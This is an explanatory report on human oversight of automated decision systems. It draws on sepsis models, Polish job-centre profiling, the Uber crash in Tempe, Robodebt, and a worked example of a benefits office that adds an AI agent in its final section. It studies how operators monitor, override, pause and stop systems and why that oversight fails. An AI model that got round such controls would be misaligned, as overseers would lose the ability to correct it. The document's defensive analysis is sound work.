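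An alert is also less useful if a doctor already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test linked to suspected sepsis, the AUROC under the sepsis definition used to train the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues found only a small drop in a similar comparison, so hospitals would need to check this locally too.

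Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### Who has to do the monitoring

Practice in hospitals is uneven. Mass General Brigham calculated the model's accuracy for every week of its test and found no drift in almost six months. Other health systems often introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to research cited by Wong, Currey and colleagues. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, calls for better practice.

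Finlayson and colleagues propose dividing the work between clinicians and a hospital committee. Before the hospital changes its patient-record software, for instance, the committee checks that each of the model's inputs will still mean the same thing, and afterwards it monitors inputs and outputs for statistical changes. Clinicians report when the model starts to behave differently for some patients. The committee must make reporting easy and tell clinicians what happened to their reports. This arrangement uses what clinicians are well placed to know, such as that a ward has started using a new test, without depending on them to detect a decline in accuracy.

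European law divides monitoring duties between organisations. The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their devices after sale, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes. The AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but the Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance already covers override rates.

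Monitoring requires information from both the provider and the deployer. The example office's provider does not know that delivery work is spreading in one town. The office's staff know their applicants, but they cannot tell from the charts whether a shift comes from a change in the applicants or an update to the software. The office's contract should therefore require the provider to notify it of every change to the model, its inputs or its threshold, so that the analyst can mark the date on the chart.

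## Giving operators ways to correct, pause and stop the system

An operator who finds a false €0 in one file needs a different control from an analyst who sees more than 295 flags in a week. Some controls affect one applicant and others 10,000, so the office has to decide in advance who may use each one.

### Six interventions, from smallest to largest

| Intervention | What the person must see first | Who may do it | How fast it must work | Reversible? | Record |
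|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The model's figure, its date and the document that contradicts it | Any operator | Minutes | Yes | Both figures, the document, the new score |
| Override one output | The evidence, and what the decision will do to the applicant | Any operator | Before the payment run closes | Partly: the office can pay late or reclaim money | The decision and a short reason |
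| Hold a group of outputs | What the cases share and how many there are | Any operator for one day, then the benefits manager | Within the hour | Yes | The list of cases, the reason, the end point |
| Report a pattern | Two or three examples | Anyone in the office | A minute to send, a week for an answer | Nothing to reverse | The report, its owner, the reply |
| Switch to the fallback | The size of the fault and the staff hours available | Benefits manager or deputy | Same day | Yes, but the backlog remains | Start, reason, cases decided by hand |
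| Stop the system | Evidence that no smaller step will contain the harm | Head of the office or deputy | Within the hour if wrong decisions are about to take effect | Only after a test | The evidence and the conditions for restarting |

The system should rescore an application whenever an operator corrects an input. When the operator replaces the bakery worker's €0 with €1,400, the flag disappears and the file is correct. If the operator only overrides the flag, the €0 stays in the file and may cause another flag.

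A group hold should suspend the system's outputs without stopping people's payments. On the day the payroll feed failed, full reviews of the 40 wrong flags would have taken 20 hours. With a group hold, the office could set those flags aside, let the payments go out, and run the model again once the wage data arrived.

Reporting a pattern comes after the group hold in the table because it can lead to retraining, which affects every later applicant, even though the report itself changes nothing immediately.

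During a fallback, people make the decisions while the model keeps running without affecting anyone, so an analyst can compare its decisions with theirs. After a stop, the model stays off until somebody approves its return. The AI Act will require that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but the office still has to work out when stopping it would help.

### Changes that end by themselves

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that people be able to change what a system does in one situation without shutting it down or altering it permanently. The change ends after a set time or event, and the system returns to its usual behavior.

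Herrmann gives the example of the emergency braking assistant in lorries, which may brake when the driver does not want it to, such as when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that paused the assistant for a set time would prevent it from staying off by mistake.

Ending a hold automatically can also be dangerous. If the example office's hold ended at five o'clock while the payroll feed was still down, the false zeros would cause wrong flags again. The hold should end when the feed has sent wages and someone has checked them.

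A temporary intervention also differs from a reconfiguration, which changes the system for every later case. Someone can turn a knob on an office coffee machine to make one stronger cup, and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If almost everybody turns the knob, somebody should change the default setting. Similarly, the example office should respond to its 700 overrides a month by improving the model or raising the threshold rather than by improving the release button.

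Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they take. For decisions about individual cases, a person can:

1. reject an output until there is new information
2. change the decision in the current case
3. change data, a threshold or a rule for that case
4. make such a change to explore its effects
5. change how the system handles certain future cases
6. influence several connected cases while watching for side effects.

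The fourth level would suit the applicant whose March income jumped to €2,300 because of holiday pay. The operator could enter the normal €1,500 on a test copy and see the flag disappear, which would show that the holiday pay had caused it. Herrmann also describes a plant operator who ignores a warning about a pump to find out whether it is right, with a spare pump ready in case it is. A benefits office should not experiment like that with a real applicant's money.

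The office's table assigns permission for each intervention by how many people it affects. Effort is a poor guide because stopping the whole system may take one press of a button, while correcting an input takes some thought but affects one person.

Herrmann also wants the screen to show everyone affected when an intervention starts and ends. If one operator in the example office holds a group of flags, the other four need to see that. These requirements come from design principles and theory, not from tests. Herrmann knows of no complete interface of this kind, so nobody has been able to measure whether one improves oversight.

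### Poland's profiles

Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects them when they do. Staff at Polish job centres had a control but hardly ever used it openly.

From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), it assigned 0 to 8 points to each personal detail and each answer in a computer-based interview, then added them up. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but staff still had to decide whether to accept its output.

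Profiling put about a third of unemployed people in a group that could not use most job programmes, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* that people had no right to appeal against their profile. If they refused profiling, they lost their unemployed status and with it their access to public healthcare. An unemployed person's best hope of correcting a mistake was therefore a staff member willing to change the profile.

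According to official statistics cited by Scott and colleagues, staff accepted 99.4% of the automatic profiles and changed the rest. The figure comes from a 2015 report and covers only the system's early period. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues add in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted even profiles they knew were wrong. Yet 44% of staff in an official evaluation said the tool was useless in their everyday work.

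In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why job centre staff criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to overrule it. They discuss ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, how managers passed policy on, and working conditions. The job centres were short of staff, so questioning a profile left less time for other people. According to the EDPS, operators elsewhere may also hold back because they fear the consequences if they override a system that later proves right.

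Delobelle and colleagues report that the Polish system recorded when staff overruled it. Without some record, nobody can learn from overrides. But an operator who changes 50 profiles in 1,000 stands out if others change only six, even if all 50 changes are right. The example office should record a reason for confirmations as well as releases, and managers should check whether decisions were correct before they ask why one operator's numbers are unusual.

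The Polish figure probably also overstates how far staff agreed with the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff worked around it without openly correcting it, and GISWatch reports that some adjusted profiles to meet an unemployed person's expectations. Staff entered the interview answers, so they could choose ones that led to a different profile. This might help the unemployed person, but the statistics would include another accepted profile, and the ministry would not learn that the scoring was wrong.

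In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which staff work. The Polish case supports this argument, because training about automation bias does little for staff who already know an output is wrong.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling violated the constitution, and the government stopped using the system a year later.

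### When agreeing takes one click

A screen's design can influence operators' decisions even if none of them trust the system. Suppose the example office lets operators confirm a flag with one click, but requires a 15-minute form and a supervisor's signature to release a payment. A careful operator releases about seven of ten flagged payments a day and spends an hour and three quarters on the forms. Across the office, the forms take 175 hours a month on top of the 500 hours of reviews. The supervisor spends another 58 hours a month on signatures, at five minutes each.

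An operator who is unsure about the last flagged application of the day can confirm the flag to leave on time. The applicant then doesn't receive the money, and the record shows that a person agreed with the system.

Call screeners in Allegheny County faced a similar imbalance because they needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" report. This may be one reason wrong labels so often led to an investigation, although the label itself may also have influenced the screeners.

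The example office could make confirmations and releases equally easy by having the operator select the document that settled the case, whether it supports the flag or the applicant. At one minute each, 1,000 decisions a month would take about 17 hours. The supervisor could check a random sample of confirmations and releases afterwards instead of signing every release.

If the office requires a second signature for releases because they spend public money, it should also require one for confirmations, because a wrong confirmation can leave a family unable to pay the rent.

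Making it as easy to override the system as to accept its output would not have solved the whole problem in Poland, where staff also had to consider their managers and surveillance. Pressure from performance targets can also discourage staff from overriding a system, even when both options are equally easy.

### Five seconds in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the system did.

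| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Warning to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | None |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent and began a one-second wait | None |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gradually | A sound |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

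Uber had introduced the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The wait gave the system time to verify the danger and the driver time to take over, but the car gave no sound or light to signal its start. After the wait, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert. Uber had also disabled the car's original Volvo emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

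Only the driver could therefore brake effectively in an emergency during that second, in which the car travelled about 20 metres. Herzberg was about four metres away when the alert sounded.

The driver had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from inside the cars.

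An earlier warning might have brought the driver's eyes back to the road. For several seconds the system could not consistently classify what it had detected, which was a reason to alert the driver. Warning the driver about every uncertain object would have caused many false alarms, but Uber's solution was to rely on the driver without providing any signal of when to act.

The EDPS recounts that software on the Boeing 737 MAX sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the software, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

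Benefits decisions allow more time, but cases can still reach the operator too late. If ten flags arrive half an hour before the payment run closes, the operator cannot complete the five hours of full reviews they require. The system should send flags early enough for a review, and the office should decide what happens to any that are still open at the deadline. If the default is to hold the payment, the applicant is paid late because the operator ran out of time.

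### Blame without control

In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over Herzberg's death. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a complex system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

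One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had relied on the control room's displays.

The Tempe crash fits the argument only in part. The driver could have watched the road and braked, so some of the blame was fair. But the driver had no say in the system's one-second wait, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking, or the decision to put one employee in the car instead of two.

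Even given Elish's argument, the office should name a person, so that applicants have somebody who must answer them and colleagues have somebody to call when the payroll feed fails. The office can choose that person using the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility: power, knowledge and self-control.

In the example office, the operator should answer for confirming a flag when a payslip on the screen clearly contradicted it. If the screen showed an unmarked false zero that no document contradicted, the data manager should answer for the missing mark. If operators had three minutes per case, the benefits manager should answer for that time limit. The record of each decision should therefore include what the operator could see at the time and how long the case had been open. Otherwise, someone investigating months later may look at a corrected file and wonder why the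 operator missed an error that the original screen didn't reveal.

### Stopping with 750 hours

Herrmann notes that people avoid an emergency stop if restarting takes a long time, and let a faulty process run instead. The example office has a strong reason to hesitate, because without the system its five operators would have to decide 10,000 applications a month. Most are simple, so the average application would take 15 minutes rather than the 30 needed for a flagged one, but the total would still be 2,500 hours. The operators have 750 hours a month, enough for 3,000 applications.

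If nobody received money without a decision, 7,000 applicants would still be waiting at the end of the month, and about 6,720 of them would have nothing wrong with their applications. The broken payroll feed would add 800 wrong flags over 20 working days, so a full stop could delay more than eight times as many honest applicants as the fault would.

For that fault, the office should leave the model running but stop it from holding payments. Operators would still review the flags, and the office would try to recover money where a flag was correct. If a fault made the system pass almost everything, this would not help, and the office would need to choose which applications to check without the model.

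Which applications operators review first depends on what happens to people while they wait. The table assumes that operators find every problem in the applications they check.

| | Payment waits for a decision | Provisional payment, check later |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | People who can least afford to wait | People whose applications most often need action |
| Honest people without money after a month | About 6,720 | None |
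| Wrong payments not yet found | None | About 236 |

When payments are provisional, the office can use the groups from its one-page statement to decide whom to check first. Of the 1,100 applicants with several small incomes, 100 need action, or one in 11, compared with about one in 30 of the 8,900 with one employer. Checking everyone in the first group takes 275 hours and finds 100 problems. In the remaining 475 hours, staff can check 1,900 people from the second group and find about 64 more. These 3,000 checks find about 164 problems in total, while checking 3,000 applicants at random would find 120.

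This order concentrates checks on people whom the system already wrongly flags more often than others, though they would have their money during the check. An office that considers the extra checks unfair could choose whom to check at random, but it would find 44 fewer problems.

Provisional payment is the better default for a short stop, if benefits law allows it. Paying this way for a month would leave 136 wrong payments undiscovered on top of the 100 the system normally misses, but thousands of people would not have to wait. But recovering the money can cause serious hardship, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed, so the office should tell applicants that the payment is provisional and let them repay in instalments.

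If the law requires a decision before any payment, people with no other income should go first. Suppose there are 2,400 of them. Their applications take 600 hours, which leaves 150 hours for 600 others, starting with those whose rent is due soonest. The office needs to find these people automatically from the application forms, because spending two minutes sorting each of 10,000 files by hand would take 333 hours, nearly half the time available.

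If payments wait during a one-week stop, the delays continue well after it ends. The office receives 2,500 applications that week and its operators decide about 750, which leaves a backlog of 1,750. In a normal month, the operators spend 500 of their 750 hours reviewing flags. They can decide 1,000 applications in the other 250 hours, so clearing the backlog by hand would take about seven weeks. If the repaired system sorts the backlog, it will flag about 175 applications, which the operators can review in a week and a half using the same spare hours.

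The office therefore needs to prepare several things while the system is working:

- a written default for applications nobody has reviewed, with its legal basis
- a search that finds urgent cases without the model or the payroll feed
- about 12 trained people from other departments, who would cover the missing 1,750 hours in a month-long stop
- a letter that tells applicants what is happening and whom to call
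- a manager and a deputy who can order the switch, including outside office hours
- a set of past applications with known outcomes, for testing the system before it returns.

It should also have operators rehearse by deciding applications by hand for an afternoon. If each application takes them 25 minutes instead of 15, the monthly capacity falls from 3,000 to 1,800, and the plan needs more staff or a different default.

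The provider's assurance that it has fixed the fault should not be enough to restart the system. The analyst first runs the repaired system on the past applications, then on the current week's without letting it affect payments, and compares its flags with the operators' decisions. The person who ordered the stop then decides whether to restart the system, and records the decision with the test results.

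## Keeping operators attentive, skilled and free to object

A release button does not help an applicant if the operator is too tired to read the payslip properly, or confirms the flag to meet a target. How well operators use their screens and controls depends on how the deployer organises their work. Much of the evidence comes from other jobs where people look for rare problems, such as airport security and cancer screening.

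### Why people miss rare problems

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force radar operators to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional irregular jumps. After 10 to 15 minutes they began to miss more jumps, and they kept getting worse until about the half-hour mark. Short breaks restored their performance.

Anyone who watches a mostly uneventful screen can have the same difficulty. Perhaps someone who approves an AI agent's requests one after another can too. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance. People missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent.

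Reviewing files is easier in one respect, because each file stays open until the caseworker decides. But people miss more problems when problems are rare, even with unlimited time to look, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how often radiologists at a US hospital missed cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%.

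The two readings had different numbers of cancers, and the six radiologists also knew that the second was a study. But no patient depended on their answers in the study, so if motivation made a difference, it should have made them more careful in the clinic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the idea that people miss rare problems because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they get worse at recognising them. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices did. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the average.

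Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. In the example office, one in 90 passed applications needs action. Suppose an operator checking one finds an odd bank deposit, of a kind ten times as common among applications that need action as among the rest. The chance that this application needs action is still only about 10%. In a flagged application, the same deposit would raise the chance from 30% to 81%. An operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would ignore the deposit in the passed application and act on it in the flagged one. However, the office checks passed applications to find the few that were wrongly passed, and a phone call about a harmless deposit takes little time.

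Telling operators to try harder may not help much. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over how they search for rare things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

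Wrong flags are common in the example office, where operators should release seven in ten flagged payments, so the low-prevalence effect mainly threatens the office's checks of passed applications. If the provider improved the system until 95% of flags were right, wrongly flagged applicants would become rare, and operators would be more likely to overlook them.

### Inserting known problems

Real threats are rare, so airports add false ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the method in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or another prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was false. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the false item removed. Otherwise, staff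 inspect the bag. Airports also use the responses to measure each screener's performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding known targets helps people find the real ones. In one experiment, students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the real targets without the added ones and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

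The benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. In another experiment, some students looked for both letters, but the researchers added extra examples of only one. The students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets drew their eyes towards shapes resembling that letter. An office that inserted only false zero incomes might therefore train its operators to notice little besides false zeros.

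Finding a letter is much simpler than judging a benefit application. Other evidence on inserted targets is also less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases was no better for detecting cancer than having two people read each image.

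Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies where people were told after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect no targets. An operator who checks passed applications should get prompt feedback on the inserted ones, but not a message saying "correct" after every routine check.

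The example office could have its operators check 90 passed applications a month and mix in ten old ones with known problems. That would raise the share of files that need action from about one in 90 to 11 in 100. The ten should cover different kinds of problem and look like ordinary files. Operators also need to keep investigating a suspicious file after they learn that it is not one of the ten. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who see threats only in inserted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the suspicious item was not inserted.

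### What training achieves

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

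| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Both groups had good advice on the other three cases, so the damage on the cases with errors was probably greater than these averages suggest. The advice still misled the physicians, although they were free to ignore it and had been warned about it in training.

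The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Some training is clearly necessary. The EDPS describes a tool in the Basque Country that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

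A general course teaches that AI systems make mistakes, but operators need to recognise the mistakes their own system makes. In the example office, new operators could decide 20 old applications, including one with a false zero, one with holiday pay and one from a delivery worker, then compare their decisions with what the evidence later showed. This seems more useful than another lecture on automation bias, but the office would have to test it.

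Practice can also be hard to evaluate. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners detected a growing share of the false threats over four years. They may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored images. The office should therefore replace its training files regularly.

### Losing the skill to work without the system

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose skills they do not use. The first operators of an automated plant could rely on what they had learned while running it by hand, but their successors would lack that practice. The example office would face this problem when it stopped the system and asked its operators to decide applications themselves.

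The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

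This looks like a loss of skill, but the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to a sharp rise in workload. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

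Another result suggests that something besides skill had changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. If reliance on AI had been the only change, the rate with AI should not have fallen below the earlier one. The study is a good reason to check for loss of skill, but it does not establish how much of the decline came from using AI.

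Loss of skill can also be hard to separate from other changes in a job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of AI in radiation oncology as evidence of harm to workers' mastery and autonomy. Mastery here includes skill, understanding the job and getting feedback on it.

Regular work without the system is a sensible precaution for an office, even if the colonoscopy result turns out to have another cause. It gives operators practice for times when the system is stopped, and lets managers see whether operators are getting slower or making more mistakes. It matters most for new staff, because an operator who has only seen applications with a flag attached has had little chance to learn what an ordinary one looks like.

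### When the work seems pointless

People can also stop paying attention because they see no point in the job. The 12 people in the 2025 workshops on checking an AI's grading had all graded tests before, and most reverted to grading the answers themselves. One said they still had to read and assess every answer, then compare the result with the AI's. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

Faas and colleagues found that a participant's aim could change how the work felt. One person checked answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI was about to fail by mistake, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. When the participants designed their own screens, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that users would not go back to grading every test.

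The example office cannot leave out those buttons, because every held payment needs a decision. It can still tell operators that their job is to pay honest people quickly and find real problems, which is easier to care about than clearing a queue.

The 2026 study followed real oversight over a longer period. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used over three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Faas and colleagues attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

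The tutors could manage the workload, but found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". Another described giving feedback on the assistant's mistakes as "empowering". But the tutors rarely saw what happened to their feedback. The lecturer wanted to judge its quality before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

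At the same time, the researchers changed the tutors' screen. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, and most valued this control. A page for sharing interesting conversations created what one tutor called "a sense of community". Tutors also received comments on their own feedback and could send messages to students. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors.

After these changes, the tutors still doubted whether their interventions mattered. One still asked whether anybody would use the reviews to improve the assistant. A better screen could not resolve this doubt, because the assistant did not keep changing in response to their comments.

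The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a screen can reveal such disagreements, but somebody in charge has to choose the standard. Operators in the example office might disagree about whether an unexplained deposit of €200 justifies holding a payment, and if the manager never decides, the outcome depends on which operator opens the file.

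The study was small, had no comparison group and gave the tutors only about three weeks with the new screen. It examined their experience of the work, not whether they caught more errors. Even so, its main lesson is that before an office spends money on a livelier screen, it should make sure that somebody acts on operators' reports and tells them the result.

### Targets and loyalty to the employer

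Alert, skilled operators may still have reasons to let errors through. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency and sent debt notices when the two did not match. The tax records gave annual income, which the scheme often spread evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits could appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work.

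Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without checking them properly, partly because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate a lack of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In theory, staff had the power and knowledge to override a notice, but management had given them a different goal.

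The example office could create the same problem with a target of ten closed flags a day. An operator who confirmed all ten without reading them would meet the target within minutes and wrongly hold about seven payments. A bonus for each release would instead encourage operators to pay people whose applications need action. It would be safer to judge a sample of both confirmations and releases by whether the evidence supported them.

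Rewards might help operators detect rare problems, but only to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned them more than common ones. When rarity and reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence.

Employers can also influence decisions without setting a target. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals followed fair recommendations no more than unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests openly.

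A human reviewer will therefore not necessarily correct a system's unfairness. If the example office wants operators to protect people with several small incomes from unjustified delays, it has to tell them so and give them time to do it. If managers praise operators only for saving money, operators will reasonably conclude that wrongly held payments matter less.

### A workload that leaves room for oversight

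The example office appears to have plenty of time, since its operators have 750 hours a month and full reviews of the flags take 500. But the rest of their oversight work takes up most of the difference:

| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,000 flags, 30 minutes each | 500 |
| Recording the document that settled each case, one minute each | 17 |
| Reviewing 100 applications with unfamiliar inputs, 30 minutes each | 50 |
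| Checking 90 passed applications and 10 with known problems, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Deciding 200 applications without the system, 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Discussing past decisions, 90 minutes a week for each operator | 30 |
| Total | 697 |

This leaves 53 hours for everything else. If one operator is away for two weeks, the office loses 75 hours. The 70 extra flags from the spread of delivery work would take another 35 hours. The office should decide in advance what to do when the hours run out, because otherwise operators will probably shorten their reviews. For example, raising the threshold until the system flags only 600 applications would save 200 hours, but the system would wrongly pass 60 more applications. A manager should make that choice openly, instead of leaving tired operators to make it case by case.

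Each operator in the example office spends about five hours a day reviewing flags, and the office should split this time into at least two blocks. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the office's operators could not finish a full review in that time. The office could alternate flags with phone calls, checks of passed applications and work without the system. It cannot determine the best block length from research on watching dials and X-rays, so it should compare the quality of decisions early and late in each block.

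For the unaided work, each operator would decide 40 applications a month, drawn at random from all that arrive. The screen would hide the system's result until the operator had decided. About eight of the 200 would need action, so operators would also practise finding problems when most applications have none.

Operators should learn at the weekly discussion what their interventions achieved. A useful report might read: "On 9 March you reported missing wages. The data manager repaired the feed, and 40 people received their money on time." The group should also review wrong confirmations, wrong releases and cases on which operators disagreed. If a disagreement comes from an unclear standard, the benefits manager should clarify the standard in writing before the next meeting.

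Operators also need more than a general promise to welcome criticism; they need protection when they disagree with the system or with how the office uses it. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the automatic profiles because the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The example office could put more specific promises in writing. An operator who records a reason that fits the evidence on the screen will not be punished if the decision later proves wrong. Managers will not score operators' performance by their number of overrides. An operator who has too little time to review a case may leave it undecided and pass it to the manager, who becomes responsible for the delay. Anyone may report a concern about the system to a named person outside the benefits department, who must reply within a week. If the manager switches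 the system on for renewals, for example, an operator can refuse to rely on its flags and report the problem without asking that manager's permission.

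## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Suppose the example office gives its operators an AI agent, a system that uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. When the older system flags an application, the agent collects wage records, works out the applicant's income, applies the benefit rules, and drafts a decision and a letter. It can also write to employers. An operator then approves or changes the draft.

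An operator can check a flag, which is a single output, against a few records, but the agent's draft rests on a dozen smaller results, each of which may depend on earlier ones. Suppose an applicant's warehouse job ended on 31 March. The agent finds no payslip for April and mistakenly fills the gap with March's wages of €1,400. Its later steps follow correctly from that mistake. It calculates an income that is too high, finds that the applicant declared no wages for April, and drafts a refusal for undeclared income.

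Small error rates also compound over many steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. On a ten-step task, it would get every step right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). That is close to the benchmark results the paper cites, which include models as old as GPT-4. Newer agents do better, but even at 99% per step, nearly one draft in ten would contain an error, or almost 100 a month for the office's 1,000 flagged applications.

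The office also can't undo everything the agent does. An operator can correct a draft, but can't take back an email that told an employer about a former employee's benefit claim.

### Checks that could not have found the error

Most of the detailed evidence on how people review agents comes from programming. Agents are most common there, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and researchers can check whether the finished work is correct. A caseworker reviewing a drafted decision has a similar problem to a programmer reviewing generated code, because both must decide whether work that looks complete is right.

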